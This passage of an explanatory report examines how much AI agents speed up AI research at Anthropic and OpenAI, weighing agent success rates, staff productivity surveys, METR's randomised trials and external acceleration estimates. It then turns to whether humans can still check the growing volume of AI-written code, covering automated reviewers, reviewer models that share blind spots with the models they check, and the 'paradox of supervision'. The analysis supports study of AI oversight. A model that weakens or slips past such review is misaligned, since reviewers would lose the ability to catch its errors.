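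OpenAI also has some evidence that researchers ask colleagues for technical help less often. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. This evidence is small-scale and partly anecdotal, but it is more persuasive than a count of agent hours because it suggests that agents are solving problems that used to take colleagues' time. It does not show whether the agents' answers were as good as those colleagues gave.

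OpenAI also sorted agents' output by type of research work. In January most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of running experiments, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. The analysis probably understates planning because it measures text, and a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence while its code may run to thousands of lines.

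### How often agents succeed

A copy of Claude, judging from session records, rated 76% of the most open-ended tasks at Anthropic as successful. This rate covers only the work that staff chose to give the model. It can rise without any change in the model if staff get better at spotting which tasks Claude can handle, and it understates improvement if they give a better model harder work. Anthropic reduces this problem by sorting tasks into four difficulty levels, but notes that changes in workload can still move the rates in the short term.

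OpenAI also uses an AI classifier. The company groups tasks by how long a person would need for them, and reports that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. The analysis leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which makes the judgements more reliable. But agents can most easily check their own work when the outcome is clear, so the rates may overstate success in research as a whole.

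Over the six months, more than half of OpenAI's successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic's rule would not count a session as a success if the user had to correct the agent, so the two companies' success rates are not comparable.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal and the way to measure it. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make a small AI training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so the results do not measure gains in the speed of real training.

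In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the open research problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

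### Choosing the next research step

Researchers spend much of their day deciding what to try next. In an Anthropic test, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher's own at 64% of the 129 moments when the researcher had started on a detour.

The 129 human choices in the test were selected because they had gone badly, so even an ordinary alternative had a good chance of beating them. Where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. The result therefore does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

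The model's win rate depends on which decisions are selected, as a rough calculation shows. If one in four of a researcher's decisions were a detour and the other three were strong, the model would win 31% of the time overall (a quarter of 64% plus three-quarters of 20%). About two-thirds of the decisions would have to be detours for the model to win half the time. Real sessions also contain many middling decisions, which neither set covers.

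The test is more useful for comparing models, since all were tested on the same moments. With 129 cases, each percentage is uncertain by eight or nine points either way, so the improvement from Claude Opus 4.5's 51% to Mythos Preview's 64% is probably real, but its size is not well established. The judge was also a Claude model and may have favoured suggestions that resembled its own.

### How much of the research Claude leads

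In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index meant to cover all its AI research and development. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, with levels from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, to place its work on this scale.

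Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the August work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. That 90% includes the work Claude led, so roughly two-thirds of all the work was at level 3, where people still direct the work closely.

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The index can include experiments and analysis as well as code. But it measures how people and AI divide the work, not how quickly or well they do it. An agent can lead a task that a person would have finished sooner. The result also depends on what staff write down and on how the company distinguishes close direction from supervision, which is hard to judge from chat messages.

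### What staff think they gain

In the 2025 study, Anthropic's engineers and researchers estimated that Claude had raised their productivity by 20% a year earlier and by 50% at the time of the survey. They used it in 28% of their work a year earlier and 59% at the time of the survey. If these are shares of working time, and the rest of the work goes at its old pace, an hour with Claude yielded about 1.7 times as much as the same hour without it a year earlier, and about 1.85 times as much at the time of the survey. So if the estimates are right, most of the increase came from using Claude for more of the work, and its effect per hour of use grew only a little.

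Averages also hide large differences between respondents, about 14% of whom reported gains above 100%. When asked about each type of task, people reported a small net decrease in time spent and a larger increase in output, but their answers about time clustered at opposite extremes. Some spent much more time on tasks they did with Claude, often because they had to debug or understand code they had not written. Others persisted with problems they would once have dropped, or tested their work more thoroughly.

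The 50% gain is harder to interpret because 27% of Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done. In the same calculation, an engineer who used to produce 100 units of work now produces 150, of which 109 involve Claude. If 27% of those 109 would not have been done without it, they account for about 29 of the 50 extra units. Their value compared with the other work depends on what they are. A speed gain is how much faster someone does a given task with AI, while a value gain is how much more useful work they deliver. Building a dashboard in an hour instead of a day is a large speed gain, but it brings no value gain if nobody opens the dashboard.

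One of Anthropic's most striking examples raises the same issue. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would presumably not have assigned someone to that job for four years, so it gained a more reliable product rather than saving four years of pay. That gain is valuable but hard to measure in engineer time. METR (2026) also cautions that reports of AI's contributions to research favour successes, which makes them hard to generalise from.

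By March 2026 the estimates were much higher. Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on anyway, so it should exclude most of the extra work that complicates the 2025 figure. Anthropic finds large gains plausible but expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because developers in earlier research overestimated how much AI helped them.

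Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what a fourfold productivity gain would mean for the company. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would do just as well without its AI if every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour. The article argues that if this were true, people should expect far more powerful AI much sooner. But a respondent who gave that figure may have been thinking of a good week, or only of the tasks where Claude helps most.

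METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic had used an earlier staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. The March poll had a larger sample, but that would not correct an error that most respondents shared.

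### From more code to faster research

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research as a whole significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That is far below both the fourfold gain that staff estimated in March and the eightfold increase in code.

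All three figures could be roughly right. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computing, speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. A ten-week research project might have three weeks of coding, three weeks of planning and interpreting, and four weeks of waiting for experiments to run. The table shows what happens when parts of it get faster.

| What gets faster | Length of project | Overall speed |
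|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 weeks | 1 |
| Coding, 8 times as fast | 7.4 weeks | 1.4 times |
| Coding, 45 times as fast | 7.1 weeks | 1.4 times |
| All staff work, 4 times as fast | 5.5 weeks | 1.8 times |

Going from 8 to 45 times as fast at coding saves only about a day and a half, because little coding time is left. Even if staff did all their work four times as fast, the project would still take more than half as long as before. Researchers can start other projects while they wait, but only if they have spare computing power. Anthropic says it has already met such limits. People can't review code as fast as the company now produces it, and staff have more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

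These companies could also measure how quickly their models improve, since better models are the ultimate goal of their research. METR points out that an analyst would have to separate AI's contribution from those of human researchers and the extra computing used in training. The results would also come late, because an improvement shows only in a finished model.

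## Testing whether higher output is a real gain

Suppose that without AI, an analyst would spend all of a 40-hour week on planned work. With a coding agent, the analyst spends 36 hours on planned work, at the same pace as before, and 4 hours building an interactive dashboard that nobody needs or opens. Building the dashboard by hand would have taken 40 hours.

The week's output took 40 hours with AI and would have taken 76 by hand, a speed gain of 1.9. But the analyst delivered only 36 hours' worth of useful work, 10% less than before, so the AI slightly reduced the value of the week's work. If asked only about the planned work, the analyst would truthfully report no change.

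Survey answers can go wrong in the same way. In METR's example, someone spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. That person could report working 3.9 times as fast, even if the website hardly matters. METR guesses that Anthropic staff have counted everything they did with AI in their survey answers, including tasks they would never have done by hand. Anthropic worded its March 2026 poll, the source of the fourfold figure, to exclude most such work, but respondents may not have followed the wording closely.

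Gains in speed can also understate the value of an AI system. An agent might let a researcher run an analysis that nobody would have attempted by hand, and the result might save the project from a dead end. An organisation wants to know the value, but speed is much easier to measure. Measuring either requires knowing what the same people would have done without the AI.

### METR's randomised trials

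Random assignment can provide that comparison. If a coin toss decides which tasks a developer does with AI, the two groups of tasks will on average be equally hard, so any difference in time will mostly be due to the AI. METR (2026) describes two trials that work this way. In the earlier one, from February to June 2025, experienced developers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and improve) listed real tasks from their own projects. METR then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task.

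In one trial, developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The 16 developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster, according to IBM's article on the trial, *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*. A task that needed 100 minutes by hand took them roughly 119 with AI, and they thought it had taken about 80.

Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has replaced many times since, so the slowdown result is out of date. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant because nearly all the large productivity figures from AI companies depend on staff estimates. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, told IBM that METR could not yet explain the misjudgement. Quentin Anthony, one of the developers, compared using the model to repeatedly pressing a button that has a 1% chance of solving the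 whole problem, which is more fun than doing the hard work.

METR began another trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. The table gives the results of both trials. The last column converts the change in time into speed, so 1.22 means 22% faster.

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
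| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals from late 2025 include zero, so these data alone do not rule out a slowdown. METR believes AI probably sped developers up by then, but considers the trial very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

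By late 2025, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to join a METR trial that would make them do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to join. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

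A trial can miss most of the gain if developers withhold a few tasks from it. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take an hour without AI and 54 minutes with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 29 hours to about 10, a saving of 65%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the measured saving is only 10%.

Developers also abandoned some tasks that METR had assigned to the group without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If people gave up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it is. Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. The finished work also varied in quality, for instance in how many tests it included, so tasks that took the same time did not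 always produce comparable work.

METR thinks its late-2025 estimates are probably too low for these developers, though it adds that the withheld tasks and missing people were a minority. But the missing people were probably the keenest users of AI, and the staff of an AI company are likely to have more in common with them than with the people who stayed.

### What workers say they gain

Surveys can collect estimates of AI's effect without requiring anyone to work without it. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing between 1.4 and 2 times as much value, depending on the question.

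For one of the value questions, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. For another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. Answers to a third question, about value as a fraction, should have nearly matched the answers about months. They did not, which suggests that people find such questions hard to answer consistently.

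Looking back a year later, survey respondents put their value gain for March 2025 at 1.3. METR's first trial was under way at the time, and task times in that trial showed a slowdown, though for different people. The developers in the trial believed they had gained about as much as the survey respondents reported, so the survey may reflect the same misjudgement.

METR's staff reported the smallest value gains of any group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff gave more realistic answers because they knew about the trial. But the staff may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well.

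METR also looked closely at the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others' claims because what they wrote did not fit its sense of what agents can do. One person's agents seemed to complete an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected the gain was more in quantity than in value.

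Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR paid roughly 70% of participants, so the sample may lean towards people with strong views about AI. METR still considers the average answers plausible. A true value gain of 2 would be very large, but still much smaller than the speed gains respondents reported.

### An upper bound from transcripts

METR tried to calculate how much AI sped up its own staff's work, instead of relying on personal estimates. It used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven staff members had produced in January 2026. GPT-5 read a condensed version of each and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. METR estimated the time people had actually spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they had typed at least one message. For example, if someone typed in 12 such periods, that counted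 as two hours, and if the finished work would have taken eight hours by hand, the time saving was fourfold.

The results ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another. METR treats each figure as a "soft upper bound" on how much AI raised that person's productivity. Staff checked 34 of GPT-5's time estimates and found them typically off by a factor of two or three, and usually too high. The method also misses time people spend reading an agent's work without typing, which can be much of the effort in a careful review.

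Some of the work would never have been done without AI. One staff member examined eight of their own sets of code changes and found that this was true of about three and a half, which made up 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. Several staff members also estimated their own speed gains over a few days, and every estimate was below the calculated figure. People in the early trial overestimated their gains, and this method apparently overstates gains even more.

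The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR timed one task at a time in its trials, so it could have missed gains of this kind. But tasks that people add to keep spare agents busy may be less valuable, and the transcripts do not show how much anyone needed the results.

### What a company could test before release

The main ways of measuring a gain have different weaknesses:

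| Design | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise tasks | The same person's tasks with and without the model | People withhold tasks or refuse to take part |
| Randomise people | Colleagues with and without the model | Differences in ability hide small gains, and colleagues share work |
| Randomise teams | Whole teams with and without the model | There are few teams, so only large gains show up |
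| Stagger access | Teams that have the model and teams still waiting for it | The comparison is short, and people are still learning |
| Ask managers | The work they see and the work they would expect without AI | Nobody observes the work without AI |

METR has considered randomising people instead of tasks. Developers would no longer have a reason to withhold particular tasks, but someone who dislikes doing half their work without AI will be even less willing to do all of it that way. The results would also be less precise, because one engineer may be several times as productive as another for reasons unrelated to AI. Randomising tasks avoids this problem by comparing each developer's work with and without AI.

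Randomising whole teams rather than individual engineers reduces the distortion from shared work. If two engineers work on the same program and only one has the new model, the other also benefits from the code it helps produce, so the measured gain shrinks. But randomising teams gives a smaller sample. Suppose the useful output of teams typically varies by 30% around the average, and a company gives the model to ten teams and withholds it from ten others. The measured difference would be uncertain by about 26 percentage points either way. The company could easily miss a gain of 15%, but it would almost certainly notice a doubling. A company whose staff report fourfold gains therefore doesn't need a huge trial to check whether those reports are roughly right.

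A company about to release a model has an advantage over METR, because it mostly needs to compare the new model with the previous one. Nobody has to work without AI, so fewer people should refuse or withhold tasks. But this comparison measures only the gain from the newest model. If each of four successive models makes staff 20% more productive than the one before, the total gain is about 107%. An error in any of the comparisons carries through to that total.

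Staggered access looks like the most practical design for the weeks before release. A lottery could give the new model to a third of teams in the first week, another third in the third week and the rest in the fifth. For four weeks the company could compare teams that had the model with teams that were still waiting. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial and use it when they want everyone to receive a treatment eventually. Starting with fewer teams also limits the damage if the model behaves badly. The average team would wait two weeks and, if the model raises output by 20%, lose less than half a week's work.

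The results would still be rough. People may be slower at first while they learn to use the model, or they may try harder because it is new. If the developer retrains the model halfway through, as Anthropic did several times with Mythos Preview, the early and late teams will be testing somewhat different models. Six weeks is also too short to find out whether anyone will use a new tool or whether an experiment was worth running.

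METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about value gains, since they may give more grounded answers than the people doing the work. In a staggered trial, managers from another department could rate finished work without knowing which model a team had used. That would be much better than asking them to imagine the same team without AI.

If even a staggered trial is too slow, a company can give staff a fixed set of tasks and assign the old or new model at random. The company could finish this test within days and count the time staff spend checking as part of each task. But because the company chooses the tasks, the test cannot show whether a better model leads staff to choose more useful work or to build more unwanted dashboards.

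METR also suggests asking people what they would accept in return for losing AI, then removing access for a month in some cases. In its survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because much of the benefit of AI goes to the employer and partly because nobody had to pay.

### From faster tasks to faster research

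Even an accurate speed gain for some tasks does not give the gain for a whole project. Amdahl's law, which the ten-week research project illustrated earlier, connects the two. Let p be the share of the original time that goes to the part that gets faster, and s the number of times faster it gets. If the project originally took 1 unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − p and the faster part takes p / s. The overall speed gain is therefore

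1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If 60% of the work becomes four times as fast, the project takes 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 of the original time, so it is 1.8 times as fast. Even if that 60% took no time, the project would still take 0.4 of the original time, so it would be only 2.5 times as fast.

The share p in this formula is measured in the time the work would have taken without AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an agent, at four times the old speed, and four hours in meetings. Without the agent, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the whole day's work 20, so p is 0.8 and the overall gain is 2.5. Using coding's share of the actual day, 0.5, would give a gain of only 1.6. When a company reports how much of their working day staff now spend with AI, that is also a share of the new time, and using it for p will give too low an answer.

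Work that depends on computing power often does not get faster, as with the four weeks of waiting in the ten-week project. Researchers can partly make up for this by running smaller experiments or choosing them more carefully. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, allows for this by using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which progress in AI software is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing to the power 0.45.

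The table compares this formula, with computing held fixed, to Amdahl's law when 60% of the time gets faster.

| How much faster staff work | Overall gain by Amdahl's law | Overall gain by Greenblatt's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 times | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 times | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| No limit | 2.5 | No limit |

The two agree fairly well for small gains but differ a lot for large ones, because Greenblatt's formula assumes that extra labour can always make some use of the same computers. This assumption is hard to believe when a nearly unlimited number of researchers would share one cluster.

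Weak judgement about which experiments to run can limit research even when choosing them takes little time. Suppose a team used to run four experiments a month, one of which produced a useful result. With agents, it now runs 16. Its best four ideas are as good as before and still produce one useful result, but the other 12 produce only one more. The team runs four times as many experiments and gets twice as many useful results.

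Review can become a bottleneck in a similar way. Suppose a job took 100 hours by hand, with 60 for writing code, 20 for reviewing it and 20 for everything else. If an agent makes the writing four times as fast, the job takes 55 hours. But if the agent's code is longer or less familiar and takes 35 hours to review, the job takes 70 hours, and the overall speedup falls from 1.8 times to 1.4 times. Amdahl's law treats the time spent on the rest of the job as fixed, but using an agent to write code can increase it.

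### Outside estimates of research acceleration

An analyst can measure how quickly a company's models improve instead of adding up all these parts. The most detailed outside attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

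The public part of the case relies mainly on an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests, including scores for models the company has not released. METR estimated how fast the index rose before and after October 2025 and found that it had since risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what else it saw, including training records, staff surveys, spending on agents and about 15 interviews. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

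The estimate depends heavily on choices in the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different ways of analysing the tests give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the result to 1.4. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that much of the acceleration visible in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with its rivals. According to Infobae, METR itself cautions that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

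METR also read public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company said that its pace had not yet doubled. METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, publicly acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help others go faster. KSL reports that METR takes no payment from the companies, although they give it access to their models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics cited METR's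 dependence on that cooperation as a reason for doubt. Still, METR saw far more than any other outside group has described seeing, and it was free to publish its main conclusions.

The pace of progress can double for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the doubling, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used this to estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

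Making progress 1.7 times as fast takes more than making staff 1.7 times as productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, research labour would have to rise about 2.6-fold if computing stayed the same. In October, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The reports came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, but they don't necessarily contradict the 1.7 figure. By Amdahl's law, if 45% of the research process became 12 times as fast and the rest did not change, the whole process would be 1.7 times as fast.

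The AI Futures Project had been more cautious in August. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that AI made coding at leading companies about twice as fast. Kokotajlo treated the 4% gain from METR's late-2025 trial as roughly a lower bound. He also considered an Anthropic staff survey in which the average reported gain was fourfold, and Greenblatt's private estimate of a 1.7-fold gain for research labour. Even under the group's most aggressive model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold by November.

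After METR's report, all the forecasters expected that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters' agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because METR's report influenced them more than anything else did and several of the methods extend trends in Anthropic's own data.

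Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computing for experiments, and METR's finding about training compute does not rule out that it did. If research labour and experimental computing both doubled, Greenblatt's formula would give twice the progress, with 55% of the increase due to labour and 45% to computing. Applying that split to METR's 80% would reduce AI's share to 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion. However, Tadepalli infers the extra computing from Anthropic's incentives. Anthropic could test the argument by publishing how much computing its experiments used.

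Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra computers only because AI had made them more useful, then AI indirectly caused their contribution too. If Anthropic would have bought them anyway, their contribution should be counted separately.

The answer affects safety policy as well as forecasts. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that the doubling is plausibly due to AI and not to computing or other inputs. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. If Tadepalli is right about the computing, the pace may have doubled without clearly meeting the policy's condition about the cause.

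## Keeping people able to check the work

A company whose agents write code and run experiments faster also has more work to check. In March 2026, Anthropic announced an automated code reviewer. According to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the company's code output per engineer had tripled in a year and review had become a bottleneck, so many pull requests were skimmed instead of read carefully. In June, Anthropic again named human review as one of the limits on its pace.

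A bottleneck like this may never show up as a queue. The team in the first example had 60 hours of reading to do each week and only 20 hours to do it in. At their old pace, the reviewers would have fallen another 40 hours behind every week. Few managers would put up with that for long, so the reviewers read faster instead, which is much harder to notice than a growing queue.

Other software companies have the same problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 people and a survey of 2,590 at a large company where AI is widely available. Reviewers there faced more and larger pull requests, often from authors who took too little responsibility for what they submitted. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review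 capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review.

### Anthropic's automated reviewer

When someone opens a pull request at Anthropic, several agents search it in parallel for bugs. They try to confirm each suspected bug, drop the false alarms, rank the rest by severity and post them as comments. A review averages about 20 minutes and costs customers $15 to $25. The agents cannot approve a change, so a person still has to do that.

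Before Anthropic had the tool, 16% of its pull requests got substantive comments, and by March 54% did. The tool finds something in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, and engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as wrong. But engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it, and the tool may have written all the additional comments, so these figures don't measure whether people read the code more carefully.

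The tool has caught some problems that people would have missed. Anthropic describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine, the kind that normally gets a quick approval. The tool flagged that the change would break the service's authentication, which checks who is logging in. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it.

Anthropic also tested the reviewer on past failures. It estimates that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. Engineers had already missed these bugs, so catching a third of them would be a real improvement. Anthropic does not say how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

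The other two-thirds would still have reached users. If a company writes three times as much code, and each line is as likely as before to cause an incident, it will have twice as many incidents even if a reviewer stops a third of the bugs (3 × 2/3). With eight times as much code, the reviewer would have to stop seven of every eight bugs to keep the number of incidents level. The actual increase may be smaller, since newer models may make fewer mistakes per line and much of the extra code may never reach users.

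### Why a clean review is not a guarantee

OpenAI also has a model review every pull request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted a lower recall (the share of real bugs the reviewer reports) to get a higher precision (the share of its reports that are right), because engineers bypass a tool that wastes their time. They want the reviewer to report a suspected bug only when this sum is positive:

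P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that catching a bug saves 120 minutes, checking a report takes 5, and the patience lost to a false alarm is equivalent to losing another 10. On average, a report that is 50% likely to be right saves 60 − 5 − 5 = 50 minutes. For one that is 10% likely to be right, the result is 12 − 5 − 9 = −2 minutes, so the reviewer should not report it, even though this means missing some real bugs. If catching the bug could save 100 hours, even a 1% suspicion is worth reporting. A company should set the reviewer to report more on its most critical code, which OpenAI's tool allows.

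A reviewer can also lack the information it needs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change made in March 2026 that caused Claude Code to keep discarding its earlier reasoning. The bug got past several human and automated reviews, automated tests and use by staff. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the same change with access to other relevant parts of the company's code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

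If a model overlooks an unusual case while writing code, a second copy reviewing that code may well overlook it too, because it has the same training. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which tests written by models repeated the error patterns of the model that wrote the code, while human errors were more varied.

OpenAI's reviewer and its code-writing agent, Codex, use the same underlying model. Engineers changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% of its comments on those written by humans. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer also found fewer in Codex's code than in human code. Shared blind spots are one possible explanation, but Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check. Still, Anthropic's figure of a third comes from bugs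 in code that its engineers wrote, and its reviewer might do worse on code written by Claude.

Using a different model to review the work does not always help. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming contest problems and review the solutions. The reviewer could not run the code and had to submit a final version.

| Who wrote the code | Solved without review | Solved after review by Claude | Solved after review by GPT-5.5 |
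|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own solutions, it repaired three and broke three. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired three and broke 13. GPT-5.5 did improve its own work, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes. The reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a different model.

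In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in material written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Song could not fully verify the records of Claude's reviews, which makes the comparison tentative.

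Murphy-Hill found that people who used AI for code review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. The most overloaded people may have been the keenest to try it, which would hide some benefit. But someone still has to judge the tool's findings and look for what it missed.

### The paradox of supervision

Some of the staff Anthropic interviewed in 2025 worried that they were losing the ability to check a model's work. Anthropic calls the problem the "paradox of supervision". Supervising a model takes skill, people need practice to build and keep that skill, and delegation takes the practice away. If all of this is true, a company that delegates more work becomes worse at catching mistakes in it.

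The interviews give some support to the claim that supervision takes skill. One senior engineer mainly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned by writing software "the hard way". Other employees thought the necessary skills were moving to a higher level. For example, early programmers managed a computer's memory by hand, which modern programming languages do automatically. One engineer was glad to have learned such low-level operations but would rather think about what the code makes possible.

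I think that comparison has a weakness. Programmers can ignore the machine instructions a compiler produces from their code because compilers very rarely get them wrong.

Models still fail often on hard tasks, so someone has to be able to read what they write. If models became as dependable as compilers, this part of the argument would no longer hold.

Staff also disagreed about how much practice they need. One admitted to losing skills as a software engineer but expected them to come back if needed. That may be right for someone with years of experience, although an engineer facing a sudden failure has no time to relearn them. It doesn't apply to junior engineers who never had the skills. Another engineer had lost only minor abilities, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well.

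Delegating work to Claude clearly changes what people practise. One employee explained that debugging a hard problem by hand means reading a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant, but the engineer learns how the system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the problem, so this happens much less. But other staff were practising more kinds of work than before, and one said that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning. The interviews cannot show whether the new practice keeps people good at finding faults, because nobody tested their skills.

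One engineer rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because it assumes that programming will someday go back to how it was before capable models. This is a good answer to people who worry about having to write code by hand again, but it doesn't address the worry about being able to supervise models, which applies only if people keep using them. Another interviewee made this distinction, and was much less concerned about working without AI than about being able to use it safely.

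### Trials of learning with AI

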